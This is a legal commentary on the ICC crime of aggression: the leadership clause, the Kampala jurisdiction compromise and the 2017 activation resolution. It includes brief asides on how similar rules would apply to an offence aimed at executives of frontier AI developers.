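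Heller's examples of foreign allies are the United States, which authorised Indonesia's invasion of East Timor, and South Africa, which colluded in Southern Rhodesia's attacks on Zambia. American or South African officials might have influenced the decisions to attack, but they would have controlled or directed the attacking state only if it was a client fighting a proxy war for them. Heller regards such proxy wars as very uncommon since the Cold War.

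### An indispensable contribution

Hajdin accepts that the clause applies to accomplices but denies that it excludes private persons. In his view, a person controls a state's action if he made an indispensable contribution to forming its policy to use armed force. Lawyers call this a "but for" test, because the state would not have adopted the policy but for that contribution. Someone who meets the test may be guilty even if he only helped or encouraged. An industrialist could meet it if his assistance tipped the decision, even if he took no part in the attack and left the final choice to others. Hajdin applies the same reasoning to a newspaper editor whose campaign created the public consent that the government needed.

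On this account, principals and accomplices are both indispensable, but the principal commits the crime and the accomplice helps or influences the principal. Like Nerlich's reading, this gives article 25(3 bis) a purpose, but it does not confine accomplices to officials. Hajdin expects few convictions, because the prosecution would still have to prove the criminal conduct and the necessary knowledge.

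Hajdin takes the word "indispensable" from Judge Hebert's opinion in the Farben case. Hebert found that the directors' activities had been indispensable to creating and equipping the Nazi war machine, but he still voted to acquit them of aggression. Equipping an army is different from forming the policy to use it, and Hajdin blurs the two when he argues that if A had not provided the means, P would not have committed aggression. A government may decide on war before it orders the weapons, in which case the supplier is indispensable to the invasion but had no part in the decision. According to Hajdin, Heller accepts that the Farben defendants' contributions were indispensable but still concludes that they could not meet the new test.

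In Just Security's *The Leadership Clause in the Crime of Aggression* (2022), Hajdin argues that the leadership clause has become part of customary international law, which binds states through their general practice rather than by treaty. Opinio Juris' *Is Aggression a Leadership Crime?* (2024) disputes this, arguing that neither the Nuremberg Charter nor the judgment treated aggression as a leadership crime. It adds that Control Council Law No. 10 had no leadership requirement, although some American judges read one into it. If that is right, a national court applying customary law could try an industrialist without considering whether he controlled the state's actions. The ICC could not, because its judges must apply the Statute, which includes the leadership clause.

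### Five people and one invasion

Suppose that a government invades its neighbour in manifest breach of the UN Charter, and that all five of the following people know the relevant facts:

- The head of government orders the attack.
- The country's most senior general argues against it in cabinet, loses, and then commands it.
- An arms manufacturer sells the government missiles for the attack.
- A newspaper editor campaigns for the war until the public accepts it.
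- The foreign minister of an allied state promises diplomatic support.

The writers did not discuss all of these people, so some of the verdicts below come from applying their tests.

| Person | Heller and McDougall | Hajdin | Nerlich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of government | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Dissenting general | Probably covered | Doubtful | Covered, as principal or accomplice |
| Arms manufacturer | Not covered | Covered if indispensable to the policy | Probably not covered |
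| Newspaper editor | Not covered | Covered if indispensable to the policy | Probably not covered |
| Allied foreign minister | Not covered, unless the attacker is a client state | Covered if indispensable to the policy | Probably not covered |

Generals are the hardest officials to classify. The clause refers to "political or military action", so a person who directs the armed forces can meet it without making foreign policy. Nerlich looks at a general's position in the state, regardless of whether he has a vote in cabinet. He points out that the clause concerns control over the state's political or military action generally, so more people may have that control than took part in the decision to go to war. There must still be some link to military force, so a minister with power over culture alone would not qualify.

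The general is a harder case for Hajdin's test. Hajdin requires every leader to have made at least an indispensable contribution to the policy, and the cabinet adopted this policy against the general's advice. His plans may have been indispensable to the invasion, but Hajdin distinguishes the policy from its execution, so that would not be enough. A test designed to widen the clause might therefore cover the editor but not the commander of the invading army.

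The general might also have done better in 1948, when the High Command judges acquitted commanders and staff officers of crimes against peace because they were below the policy level. Today's clause refers to military action, which gives a prosecutor an argument that was not available then, so the newer test may be wider for the most senior officers. His dissent would probably not protect him under either test, because he went on to carry out the policy he had opposed.

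In Hajdin's view, whether the head of the missile manufacturer can be an accomplice depends on the market. He may be one if only his company can make the missiles and the government would not have chosen war without them. If a competitor would have filled the same order, he is not an accomplice, even though his actions and knowledge are the same. Heller and McDougall would exclude him in both cases.

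Nerlich does not consider private persons. He writes of people high enough in the hierarchy to shape the aggressor state's policy, which suggests that a manufacturer or an editor would fall outside the leadership test. Taken alone, though, his phrase about the power to shape decision-making might cover a manufacturer with enough access to the cabinet.

The editor would be harder to convict in practice, even under Hajdin's test, because the prosecution would have to prove that the government would have kept the peace without his campaign. That would be difficult to show, since governments have many ways of persuading the public and ministers on trial would have a motive to blame the press.

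Article 25(3 bis) requires an accomplice to control or direct the action of "a State", and does not expressly say that this must be the attacking state. Read literally, it would allow a prosecutor to charge the allied foreign minister as an accomplice because he directs his own country's policy. Heller rejects that reading but concedes that the text is ambiguous. If the minister's government lends its territory for the attack, he would be a leader of an aggressor state, because article 8 bis lists that as an act of aggression in its own right. The clause would then cover him under either reading.

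### Position or causation

Hajdin's test, as he usually states it, turns a rule about position into a rule about causation. The clause requires that a person be "in a position" to control or direct the state. A head of government is in that position the day before an invasion, and would be even if no invasion took place. Hajdin's test requires an indispensable contribution, which can be identified only afterwards, by asking what would have happened without that person.

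The definition already covers causation separately by requiring that the accused planned, prepared, initiated or executed the act. If the leadership clause were a stronger causal requirement, the words "in a position" would add nothing.

Causation is also a poor way to identify leaders. If a cabinet of seven votes unanimously for war when four votes would have been enough, no minister's vote was indispensable. On a strict "but for" test, then, none of the seven controlled the decision by voting, yet the footnote to the Elements was written for people who decide together. The test can also cover people nobody would call leaders. A junior intelligence officer whose false report convinced the cabinet that it would win easily may have been indispensable to its decision.

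Some of Hajdin's sentences suggest a better version of the test. He describes the industrialist as "being in a position to decisively influence" the policy, a power the man holds whether or not he uses it. On that version, a person would qualify if the government had to obtain his agreement before it could go to war. The intelligence officer would not qualify, because nobody needed his consent, and the cabinet ministers could qualify together. But the power to stop a war by refusing is very close to the power to frustrate a crime, which is how the ICC identifies principals. Hajdin would then find it harder to keep his accomplices separate from principals, which is an important part of his argument.

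The position-based reading would exclude a manufacturer who knew of the plan, wanted the war and supplied the weapons that made it possible, even though he may deserve punishment more than a reluctant minister. Heller fairly complains that the Statute offers no lesser charge for him. But the states at Kampala chose to apply the leadership restriction to accomplices as well as principals, and judges who treated indispensable help as control would undo much of that choice.

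The most defensible reading is therefore that a private person can commit aggression if he has real power over what the state does, for example because ministers take his orders. This is narrower than Hajdin's reading and slightly wider than Heller's. Wealth, a monopoly on weapons or a large readership may help him gain such power but do not amount to it. No ICC judge has ruled on the point, though Ukrainian courts have had to interpret the clause since 2022.

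Drafters of an offence aimed at the executives of frontier AI developers would face the same choice. A test of position would cover the people who can decide whether the company trains or releases a model. A test of indispensable contribution could also cover the head of the only firm able to make the necessary chips, although he had no say in what the developer did with them.

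## 2010: what the Kampala amendments settled on jurisdiction

The leadership clause determines who within a state can be prosecuted for aggression. The Kampala conference also had to decide which states' leaders the Court could try, which was harder. Delegates arrived with a definition of the crime almost ready for adoption and spent most of their effort on jurisdiction.

### A crime nobody could charge

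When states negotiated the Rome Statute in 1998, many supported including aggression, but they could not agree on how to define it or what role the UN Security Council should play. According to a negotiator's account quoted in *The crime of aggression and public international law* (Wong, 2016), the mood was too hostile for detailed talks, and some delegations feared that the dispute would cause the whole treaty to fail. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing states, suspected that other governments were using the difficulties as a pretext for leaving the crime out.

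The drafters still included aggression among the Court's crimes, but they added a paragraph to article 5 that barred the Court from acting on it until states had adopted a definition and set the conditions for trying it, both consistent with the UN Charter. Silvia Fernández de Gurmendi, who later chaired talks on the subject, called this a "codified impasse". The compromise helped win the votes for the treaty. The Statute required a review conference seven years after it took effect in 2002, and states used that conference to adopt the definition and conditions.

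### The Security Council and the aggressor's consent

The Security Council's five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) wanted the Court to wait until the Council had found that an act of aggression had occurred. The UN Charter assigns such findings to the Council, and the International Law Commission's 1994 draft of the Court's statute contained the same condition. Most of the other states in the negotiations rejected it. As the American Branch of the International Law Association summarises their case, the Charter gives the Council primary but not exclusive responsibility for peace, and the Council makes its findings to justify its own measures, not to decide guilt. The Council had also rarely called anything aggression, so a court that depended on it might never open a case. Each permanent member could also veto a finding against itself or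 an ally.

The negotiators had settled one part of this dispute before Kampala. They agreed that a Council finding could at most be a procedural step towards an investigation and that the judges would decide for themselves whether a state had committed aggression. Otherwise a defendant could not have contested an essential element of the charge.

Delegates also disagreed about whether the aggressor's state had to consent. Ambos, in *The crime of aggression after Kampala*, reports that most European states, except Switzerland and Greece, wanted this condition, while mainly African, Latin American and Caribbean states strongly opposed it. This dispute was linked to the one over the Council, because a permanent member could more easily accept a Court that acted without the Council if its leaders were safe from prosecution until its government agreed to the new rules. Kreß and von Holtzendorff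 (2010), in their insider account *The Kampala Compromise on the Crime of Aggression*, say that the best strategy was therefore to settle consent first and hope that France and the United Kingdom, the only permanent members that had joined the Court, would then give way on the Council.

The compromise took shape in the last six days. On 6 June Argentina, Brazil and Switzerland proposed separate rules for cases that the Council referred and for all other cases. The Court could not have heard those other cases until seven-eighths of the members had ratified, but its ordinary rules would then have applied to every member. Canada replied on 8 June by proposing that every state concerned would have to opt in unless the Council had found aggression. A day later the two sides produced a joint text that applied the ordinary rules to members, let any member opt out, and excluded states outside the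 treaty altogether.

This still left the Council's role open. Christian Wenaweser of Liechtenstein, the conference's president, waited until the afternoon of the last day to circulate a text that rejected the permanent members' monopoly. Shortly after midnight he added a final delay to the text and asked whether the delegates agreed. France and the United Kingdom stayed silent. Japan complained that the amendments rested on a "dubious legal foundation" but said it would not break the consensus.

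### Article 15 bis, step by step

Article 15 bis governs cases that a State Party refers or that the Prosecutor opens on his or her own initiative. It allowed the Court to try only acts committed at least a year after thirty States Parties had ratified the amendments. The States Parties also had to take a further decision after 1 January 2017, by consensus or a two-thirds majority. An understanding annexed to the conference's resolution made clear that jurisdiction would start from that decision or one year after the thirtieth ratification, whichever came later. The resolution expressed a wish to activate the jurisdiction "as early as possible", although its terms guaranteed a wait of more than six years. Ambos quotes Donald Ferencz, whose father had been a prosecutor at Nuremberg, as later comparing the result to a doctor who puts a patient into a coma to save the patient's life.

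Paragraph 4 lets a State Party opt out by telling the Court's Registrar that it does not accept jurisdiction over aggression it commits. It must do so before the act in question, and it can do so before ratifying the amendments. It may withdraw the declaration at any time and must consider withdrawing it within three years, but the article sets no consequence for keeping it.

The opt-out declaration shields a state from cases about its own aggression, but does not clearly block cases about attacks on it. Under the joint text of 9 June, opting out would also have blocked cases about attacks on the state's own territory. The final wording mentions only acts of aggression that the state itself commits. A government could therefore ratify, count towards the thirty ratifications required, opt out, and still want the Court to try the leaders of any state that attacked it. Ambos finds this combination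 strange and suggests that another motive might be to help bring the Security Council's power of referral into effect.

Under paragraph 5, the Court may not try nationals of states outside the treaty for aggression, nor may it try aggression committed on those states' territory. The American Branch believes the US delegation, which had no vote, saw tremendous value in this exemption.

The words "or on its territory" mean that a member state's leaders can attack a non-member without risking an aggression trial, even if their own country has ratified the amendments. Kreß and von Holtzendorff read the paragraph this way, as does the American Branch. Ambos thinks the Court could still act because the accused are nationals of a member, but this reading is hard to accept because it would leave the reference to territory with almost no effect. He argues more convincingly that a member's leaders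 are not exempt merely because they attacked another member alongside a non-member, although some commentators dispute even that.

If a case passes these tests and the Prosecutor finds a reasonable basis to investigate, the Prosecutor must check whether the Security Council has found an act of aggression by the state concerned, and notify the UN Secretary-General. If the Council has made that finding, the Prosecutor may go ahead. If it makes none within six months, the Prosecutor may still go ahead with the approval of the Court's Pre-Trial Division, unless the Council has suspended the case under article 16, which it can do for renewable periods of twelve months.

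This procedure reverses the effect of a veto. Under the permanent members' proposal, any one of them could have prevented a case by blocking a finding of aggression. Under article 15 bis, the Council's failure to make a finding does not block a case, and because a suspension needs a resolution, one permanent member can veto an attempt to halt a case. The article does not cover an express Council finding that no aggression occurred. Ambos would treat this like a failure to make a finding, so that the Prosecutor could apply to the judges after six months. The judges might well give the Council's opinion weight, but it would not bind them.

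The judges' approval is also a stricter check than usual. The Prosecutor ordinarily needs permission from a Pre-Trial Chamber only when acting without a referral. For aggression, if the Council has made no finding, the whole Pre-Trial Division of at least six judges must give permission, even when a State Party has referred the case. Under paragraph 10, these rules do not affect the other crimes. The Prosecutor could investigate massacres by an invading army from the first day, while waiting for permission to investigate the decision to invade.

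### Article 15 ter: when the Council refers

Article 15 ter covers cases that the Security Council refers to the Court. It repeats the conditions on timing but omits the opt-out, the exclusion of states not party to the Statute, the six-month wait and the Pre-Trial Division's approval. Another annexed understanding confirms that the Court has jurisdiction whether or not the state concerned has accepted it. Kreß and von Holtzendorff note that even the firmest supporters of a consent rule readily accepted this. The Council does not have to find that aggression has occurred; it could approve an investigation and leave that judgment to the Court.

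In practice the Security Council's referral power favours its permanent members, especially China, Russia and the United States, which are not parties to the Rome Statute. They can vote to refer another non-party state's leaders to the Court, and each can veto a referral of its own leaders. Any other non-party state has to rely on a permanent member to veto a referral. France and the United Kingdom can also veto referrals, so they need an opt-out declaration only against cases that start in some other way.

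### Two amendment rules and one disputed sentence

Article 121 of the Rome Statute has two rules for bringing an adopted amendment into force. Under paragraph 4, the general rule, an amendment binds every member a year after seven-eighths of them have ratified it. With 125 members, that would take 110 ratifications. Any member that had not accepted the amendment could then leave the treaty at once.

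Paragraph 5 applies to amendments to articles 5, 6, 7 and 8, which list and define the crimes. Such an amendment takes effect only for members that accept it, one year after each accepts. Under the paragraph's second sentence, the Court "shall not exercise its jurisdiction" over the new crime when it is committed by nationals of a member that has not accepted the amendment, or on that member's territory.

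Neither amendment rule in article 121 fitted aggression well. The crime was already in article 5, and the Kampala text also inserted new rules on jurisdiction after article 15, so it was doubtful that paragraph 5 covered the whole amendment. Under paragraph 4, a crime that states had listed in 1998 would, oddly, have needed far more ratifications than a completely new one. Some delegates argued that no ratification was necessary, since article 5 mentioned only adopting a provision, but that would have given national parliaments no say in a decision about war. The drafting history does not settle the question. Two separate working groups had written articles 5 and 121 in Rome, and Roger Clark, one of the negotiators, found no clear intention about how the articles fitted together.

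Delegates also disagreed about the second sentence of paragraph 5. Read literally, it exempts the nationals of any member that has not accepted the amendment, wherever they commit the crime. This would give a member that refused the amendment more protection than a state that never joined the treaty, whose nationals can ordinarily be tried for what they do on a member's territory. To avoid that result, some delegates read the sentence as treating the refusing member like a non-member, so that the Court could act if the victim state had accepted the amendment. The wording does not naturally support this reading, and the conference did not endorse it on 10 June, when it added war crimes involving poison, gas and expanding bullets.

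The resolution on aggression provides that the amendments "shall enter into force in accordance with article 121, paragraph 5". Article 15 bis, however, allows the Court to act "in accordance with article 12", the ordinary rule on territory and nationality, unless the aggressor state has opted out. The conference did not expressly address a member state that neither ratifies nor opts out, and the narrow and broad views differ on how to treat such a state.

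On the narrow view, the reference to paragraph 5 brings in both of its sentences, so the leaders of a member that has not ratified are exempt. The main argument for this view is textual: states joined the Court with a written assurance about amendments to the list of crimes, and if the conference meant to withdraw that assurance for aggression, it should have said so. The narrow view makes the opt-out less useful, since a government could get the same protection by not ratifying. But the opt-out would still have some use, because a state might ratify and opt out, as Ambos's example shows.

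On the broad view, those leaders can be prosecuted unless their state has opted out. Kreß and von Holtzendorff argue that the resolution refers to paragraph 5 only for entry into force, which only that paragraph's first sentence covers. They also argue from the drafting history that delegates invented the opt-out as a compromise between ordinary jurisdiction and Canada's opt-in, and that it could not serve as one if a state had to ratify before its leaders faced any risk. The American Branch adds that article 5 had authorised the conference to set the conditions for jurisdiction, and that under article 12 every member had already accepted the Court's jurisdiction over the four listed crimes.

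The conference's summary gives the broad view some further support. According to the International Criminal Court's *Official Records of the Review Conference of the Rome Statute* (2010), without a Council referral the Court would lack jurisdiction over crimes committed by non-members' nationals or on their territory, and over members that had declared that they did not accept it. The summary does not mention members that had simply failed to ratify. This is useful evidence of how the organisers understood the deal, but it cannot settle what the treaty means.

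The broad view better explains the bargain, while the narrow view better explains article 121. Kreß and von Holtzendorff come close to conceding this when they describe the legal basis as "perhaps not rock solid". They hoped states would agree on an interpretation but were willing to leave the matter to the judges if not.

Supporters of a wholly new crime, including one about AI, could not use all of these arguments. Aggression had been on the Court's list from the start, so one could argue that members had accepted it by joining. A new crime added to article 5 would come under article 121(5) without that complication, and on a literal reading of that paragraph's second sentence, members that did not ratify would be exempt.

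### Four invasions

Four hypothetical invasions show the practical difference. In each, a different state invades a State Party that has ratified the Kampala amendments. The invasion is a manifest breach of the UN Charter and takes place after the Court's jurisdiction has begun. The Security Council neither refers the case nor suspends it, and the Pre-Trial Division approves an investigation. The invading troops also shoot prisoners, which is a war crime.

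| Invading state | Aggression, narrow view | Aggression, broad view | War crimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the treaty | No jurisdiction | No jurisdiction | Jurisdiction |
| Party that has ratified | Jurisdiction | Jurisdiction | Jurisdiction |
| Party that has opted out | No jurisdiction | No jurisdiction | Jurisdiction |
| Party that has done neither | No jurisdiction | Jurisdiction | Jurisdiction |

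The last column is the same in every row because the shootings take place on a member's territory, which is enough to give the Court jurisdiction. A general from a state outside the treaty could therefore be tried for ordering the shootings, but the president who ordered the invasion could not be tried for aggression. The president would be liable for the killings only if prosecutors could connect him to them.

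The two views differ only over a state party that has neither ratified the amendments nor opted out. Every member was in that position when the conference ended. On the narrow view, a government can stay there indefinitely without declaring or explaining anything. On the broad view, it has to lodge a public declaration that it does not want its leaders tried for aggression. Some governments would find that embarrassing, which is one reason the choice between the two views matters politically.

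If the victim is a member that has not ratified the amendments, Kreß and von Holtzendorff would still allow a case against the leaders of an aggressor that has ratified them, since the leaders' nationality is a sufficient link. The literal reading of article 121(5) could block that case, because the crime took place on the territory of a member that had not accepted the amendments. According to the American Branch, delegates had paid much less attention to the victim's ratification than to the aggressor's.

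Supporters of the broad view disagree about cases in which neither state has ratified the amendments. Kreß and von Holtzendorff think the Court has no jurisdiction in these cases, because at least one of the two states must have accepted the amendments. Ambos finds it convincing that, after thirty ratifications and the further decision, the amendments would be in force for all members, so only an opt-out would protect the invading state from jurisdiction.

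If the victim state is outside the treaty, article 15 bis(5), on the usual reading, excludes aggression in all four cases. The Court could still try nationals of the three member states for war crimes. In all variations, a Security Council referral would remove the obstacles to an aggression case, provided that no permanent member vetoed the referral.

### Was consent worth the price?

The best argument for requiring consent is that in an aggression trial, the court judges a government's decision to go to war. A court can convict a soldier of shooting a prisoner without deciding whether his country was entitled to fight, but to convict a leader of aggression it must find that the state itself broke the UN Charter. A state that never accepted the new rules may reasonably object to that. The International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states, can decide a case about such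 a war only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction.

There is also a practical argument for requiring consent. The Court depends on governments for arrests and evidence, and a government that felt threatened by aggression trials might leave the treaty or never join it, which would weaken the Court's power over genocide and war crimes as well. The US delegation feared that the definition would criminalise leaders who had used force lawfully. A consent rule gives states with this fear some protection if a rival tries to use the Court against them.

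One objection is that a country can try a foreigner for a murder on its soil without asking his government's permission. The invaded state also has an interest, and may have joined the Court because it feared its neighbour. The need to find fault with the invading state distinguishes aggression from other crimes, but it does not explain why only the invader's consent should count. The requirement of a "manifest" violation also addresses worries about lawful or doubtful uses of force more precisely than a consent requirement does, since it does not protect leaders whose legal case for using force is hopeless.

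Consent cannot justify everything in article 15 bis either. When a state that has ratified attacks one outside the treaty, the accused leaders' state has accepted the Court's jurisdiction over aggression, yet paragraph 5 still blocks the case. This result is usually defended on grounds of reciprocity, meaning that a government that will not put its own leaders at risk should not benefit when another state attacks it. That may seem fair between governments, but it leaves the invaded population without recourse because of their rulers' choice.

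In return for these limits, supporters of the amendments obtained a definition and a route to trial that did not depend on the Security Council. Ambos calls this a success for the Court's independence but gives the jurisdictional rules a mixed assessment, since the exceptions may undermine the Court's legitimacy. The United States did not lobby against adoption, and nobody called a vote on the text.

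It is hard to say whether supporters could have obtained more. France and the United Kingdom were isolated among the members, which suggests that they might have lost a vote. But winning one would have required two-thirds of all members, and it was unclear whether enough delegations were in Kampala. Supporters had good reason to avoid that risk, but excluding non-members was a major concession. It put three of the five permanent members of the Security Council, along with every other non-member, beyond the Court's reach, and no later decision by the victim could change that.

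The wording left unclear how the amendments applied to members that had not ratified them, which made agreement easier because each side could keep its own interpretation. The members returned to the question when they activated the Court's jurisdiction over aggression in December 2017. The Kampala resolution also provided for a review of the amendments seven years after that jurisdiction began, which gave opponents of the other limits on jurisdiction a deadline for preparing their case.

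## 2017–2018: how the Court's jurisdiction was activated and narrowed

Palestine became the thirtieth state to ratify the Kampala amendments in June 2016. The only remaining step before the Court could try anyone for aggression was a further decision by its members. Some governments do not recognise Palestine as a state, so a defence lawyer might have disputed the count, but four more members had ratified by November 2017. About a week before Palestine ratified, diplomats and academics had met at Princeton to prepare for the members' decision. According to the Permanent Mission of Liechtenstein's *Seminar for States Parties to the Rome Statute of the ICC* (2016), the hosts included Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Liechtenstein, Slovenia and Tunisia.

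Activation needed the votes of two-thirds of the members, or 82, and no government opposed it in principle. But members still disagreed about whether the Court could try the leaders of a State Party that had neither ratified the amendments nor opted out. The broad view held that it could, and the narrow view held that it could not. If the members activated the jurisdiction without settling this question, the judges would one day decide it, and several governments did not want to take that risk.

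### A year of position papers

The members spent most of 2017 in talks chaired by Nadia Kalb, an Austrian diplomat. The ICC Assembly of States Parties' *Report on the facilitation on the activation of the jurisdiction* (2017) reproduces the papers each side submitted. In March, Canada, Colombia, France, Japan, Norway and the United Kingdom set out the narrow view and argued that the Assembly had to confirm it before activating the jurisdiction. Liechtenstein replied in April, and Argentina, Botswana, Samoa, Slovenia and Switzerland followed in August. They defended the broad view and called the request for clarification an attempt to rewrite the Kampala compromise.

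Liechtenstein pointed out that a government worried about the broad view could protect itself by opting out. Supporters of the narrow view asked why a state should have to opt out of something it had never joined. Some governments also thought they would need their parliament's approval to opt out.

In October, France and the United Kingdom proposed a paragraph stating the narrow view and said they would join a consensus only if the decision included it. Palestine offered a rival paragraph quoting the opt-out rule in article 15 bis. Switzerland proposed a decision that would activate the Court's jurisdiction without mentioning its scope, and more than thirty delegations later supported that approach.

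### The last night in New York

The Assembly met in New York from 4 to 14 December 2017. *On the Activation of ICC Jurisdiction over the Crime of Aggression* (Kreß, 2018) gives the fullest account of the bargaining. Kreß is not neutral, since he had advised the German delegation, favoured the broad view and helped draft one of the failed compromises, but the official statements support his account of the outcome.

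Two proposals would have let each side keep its legal opinion. Kreß wrote one with Dapo Akande, an Oxford professor who holds the narrow view. Under it, a state could tell the Registrar by letter that it held the narrow view, and the Court would treat the letter as an opt-out if the judges preferred the broad view. Brazil, Portugal and New Zealand suggested instead that the Assembly's president list every member that wanted an exemption, and that the Assembly decide that the Court had no jurisdiction over aggression by those states' nationals or on their territory.

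France and the United Kingdom rejected both. The other members could have called a vote, but they were unsure of the result, and Kreß reports that many delegations thought it unwise to outvote those two states on such a sensitive matter. The supporters of the broad view had to accept the paragraph they had opposed all year or risk delaying activation indefinitely.

France and the United Kingdom had this leverage because the Kampala conference had required a second decision before the Court could exercise jurisdiction over the crime. If drafters of an AI risk crime postponed jurisdiction in the same way, they would give similar leverage to the states where frontier developers are based.

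Late on the final evening, the Assembly's two vice-presidents circulated a compromise text, the ICC Assembly of States Parties' *Activation of the jurisdiction of the Court over the crime of aggression* (2017). It included the French and British demand, followed by a paragraph reaffirming the independence of the judges. France, with British support, then asked to move that paragraph into the preamble. Switzerland objected, and for a short time the decision depended on where the paragraph would go. South Africa, Samoa and Portugal helped keep the talks going, and France and the United Kingdom did not insist. The Assembly adopted the text by consensus at about 12.40 a.m. on 15 December, although its records give the date as 14 December because delegates had stopped the conference clocks.

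### The resolution, paragraph by paragraph

The final text is resolution ICC-ASP/16/Res.5, printed in the ICC Assembly of States Parties' *Official Records* (2017). It has four operative paragraphs and a preamble that recalls both article 15 bis(4), on which the broad view depends, and article 121(5), on which the narrow view depends.

Paragraph 1 of the resolution activates the Court's jurisdiction over aggression from 17 July 2018, twenty years to the day after states adopted the Rome Statute. The activation covers cases referred by the Security Council and cases that start in other ways. The seven months between the resolution's adoption and that date gave the Court time to prepare the Pre-Trial Division for its new task of authorising aggression investigations.

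Paragraph 2 first confirms that the amendments take effect for each member one year after it ratifies or accepts them, which nobody disputed. It then adds that, when a state refers a situation or the Prosecutor opens an investigation on their own initiative, the Court "shall not exercise its jurisdiction" over aggression committed by a national, or on the territory, of a member that has not ratified. By using the verb "confirms", the Assembly presented this narrow view as what the Statute had always meant. The limit does not apply to Security Council referrals.

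The words "or on the territory" in paragraph 2 matter as much as the exemption for nationals, because they also bar cases in which a member that has ratified the amendments attacks one that has not. Under the version of the broad view in Liechtenstein's paper, the Court could have tried the attacker's leaders in such a case. A government that stays outside the amendments therefore protects its own leaders from trial for aggression, but if another state invades it, the Court cannot try the invader's leaders for that crime unless the Security Council refers the case.

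Paragraph 3 reaffirms article 40(1) of the Statute, which guarantees the judges' independence, and article 119(1), under which the Court itself settles any dispute about its judicial functions. Kreß considers the paragraph little more than a symbolic concession, since an Assembly resolution could not have taken these powers away. A judge who doubts paragraph 2 can still cite paragraph 3 of the same resolution. The Coalition for the ICC's *Summary Day Nine* (2017), a report by a network of campaign groups, described the result as a limit on jurisdiction that left the judges independent in ruling on it.

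Paragraph 4 calls on the remaining members to ratify.

Thirty-two delegations made statements after the text was adopted without a vote. According to Public International Law & Policy Group's *ASP Plenary Meetings* (2018), none of the states that spoke claimed to be genuinely happy with the text. The official records, however, include some favorable statements. Japan welcomed a decision based on the reading it had held since Kampala, and Samoa, which had argued for the broad view, called the outcome the best Christmas gift ever.

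### Can a resolution settle what a treaty means?

France declared that the resolution had settled the disagreement, and the United Kingdom called paragraph 2 an "authoritative, unqualified and clear interpretation". Switzerland said in the same meeting that it did not share the legal view in the resolution. Liechtenstein, speaking also for Cyprus, expected the Court to apply the law as adopted at Kampala. Argentina, Palestine and Slovenia also kept their earlier positions, and Costa Rica said that interpreting the Statute was the Court's job.

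Under article 31(3) of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an interpreter must take into account any later agreement between the parties about what their treaty means, and any later practice that shows such an agreement. If the December resolution is an agreement of this kind, it is strong evidence for the narrow view.

Akande denies that paragraph 2 of the activation resolution is necessarily an agreement of all the parties, as the Vienna Convention requires, in *An Analysis of why the ICC does not have Jurisdiction*, a February 2018 comment on ICC Forum. His doubts carry extra weight because he thinks the narrow view is right. Consensus means that nobody blocked a text, and the International Law Commission has warned that it does not always mean agreement on the substance. Several states rejected paragraph 2 immediately after adopting it, and some members were absent.

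Even a real agreement might not bind the judges. In the 1960s the International Law Commission thought that such an agreement had to be read into the treaty, but more recently it has said that an interpreter must give it appropriate weight but that it is not necessarily binding. The International Court of Justice was similarly cautious in its 2014 judgment on Japanese whaling. It held that resolutions of the International Whaling Commission were not binding, but that those adopted by consensus or unanimously could be relevant to interpreting the whaling treaty.

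Akande contrasts paragraph 2 with the understandings that states annexed to the Kampala amendments in 2010. States also adopted the understandings by consensus without every member present, but no member objected to them over the next seven years, which is better evidence of real agreement. He would still use paragraph 2 to confirm a reading reached on other grounds, or to help resolve an ambiguity.

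France argued instead that the Assembly had acted under article 119(2), which lets it try to settle disputes between members over the meaning of the Statute. This argument is weak because article 119(2) excludes disputes about the Court's judicial functions, and whether the Court may try a particular defendant is plainly a judicial question.

How much paragraph 2 matters therefore depends on how clear the Statute is without it. If the Statute already requires the narrow view, the paragraph changes nothing. If the broad view is clearly correct, the judges should disregard the paragraph, because the Assembly was trying to amend the Statute without the required ratifications. Paragraph 2 matters most if the judges find the Statute ambiguous, because it gives them a reason to choose the narrow view.

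### The best case for each view

Akande's case for the narrow view begins with how the Kampala amendments could become law. He argues that the conference had to follow article 121, because article 5(2) required states to define the crime in accordance with it. He therefore rejects the view of some negotiators that the conference could invent a special procedure for aggression. The conference chose article 121(5), and on his reading the exemption in that paragraph is a treaty right that other states cannot take away by ratifying an amendment.

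He also answers the claim that members accepted jurisdiction over aggression in advance by joining the Court. War crimes were on the original list of crimes too, yet when the same conference added new ones, it accepted that the exemption applied to them. He bases the requirement of consent on the International Court of Justice's 1954 *Monetary Gold* judgment, under which an international court should not decide a case that requires ruling on the legal responsibility of a state that has not consented.

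Supporters of the broad view reply that an amendment's entry into force for a state is separate from the Court's jurisdiction over individuals. They note that the Court can try a non-member's national for war crimes committed on a member's territory without the non-member becoming a party to the treaty.

The broad view's supporters also argue that the exemption in article 121(5) is less absolute than it looks. Its wording contains no exception for Security Council referrals, yet every member accepts that the exemption does not apply to them. Liechtenstein argued that if the context can justify that exception, it can justify one for aggression, where article 15 bis lets the Court act "unless" the state has opted out. Liechtenstein added that under the narrow view, an aggressor could protect its leaders either by refusing to ratify or by ratifying and then opting out.

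Akande answers that all the members agreed to the exception for Security Council referrals, whereas a substantial group has always rejected the one for aggression. Distinguishing entry into force from jurisdiction does not help much either, because the disputed sentence is expressly about jurisdiction. A court would probably adopt the narrow view on the text alone, and paragraph 2 makes that more likely.

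### What the judges could still decide

The Prosecutor would have to take a position before any judge did, when deciding whether to seek an investigation into an attack by a member that had not ratified. If the Security Council had made no finding of aggression, the case would go to the Pre-Trial Division, which could accept the broad view. The resolution does not prevent this, and paragraph 3 expressly preserves the judges' independence. France and the United Kingdom therefore did not get complete certainty. Kreß suspects that they would have been safer with one of the rejected compromises, because it would have protected them whichever view the judges took.

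The resolution also left other questions open, including whether states that joined the Court after 2010 are bound by the aggression amendments without ratifying them separately. Under the Vienna Convention, a state that joins an amended treaty normally accepts the amended version unless it indicates otherwise, so these states might be bound. The six states that submitted the March paper had asked for an answer to this question.

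Another question is whether a non-member state could accept the Court's jurisdiction over aggression by declaration, as it can for the other three crimes. Akande thinks it could not, because article 15 bis categorically excludes non-members.

### How many states have ratified, and whose leaders can be tried

The UN Secretary-General keeps the official list of ratifications, published in the UN Treaty Collection. The Assembly's 2017 report, citing that list, gives 30 ratifications by 26 June 2016 and 34 by 7 November 2017. The total was 35 by the end of that year. For July 2025, *The Nuremberg Academy contextualises the ICC ASP special session* (Gavira Díaz and Petrossian, 2025) gives 49, as did campaign groups, while a press report gave 41. The figure of 49 is more credible because it comes from specialists writing about the amendments, and 41 may be out of date. But 49 is a secondary count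 and may differ from the official one.

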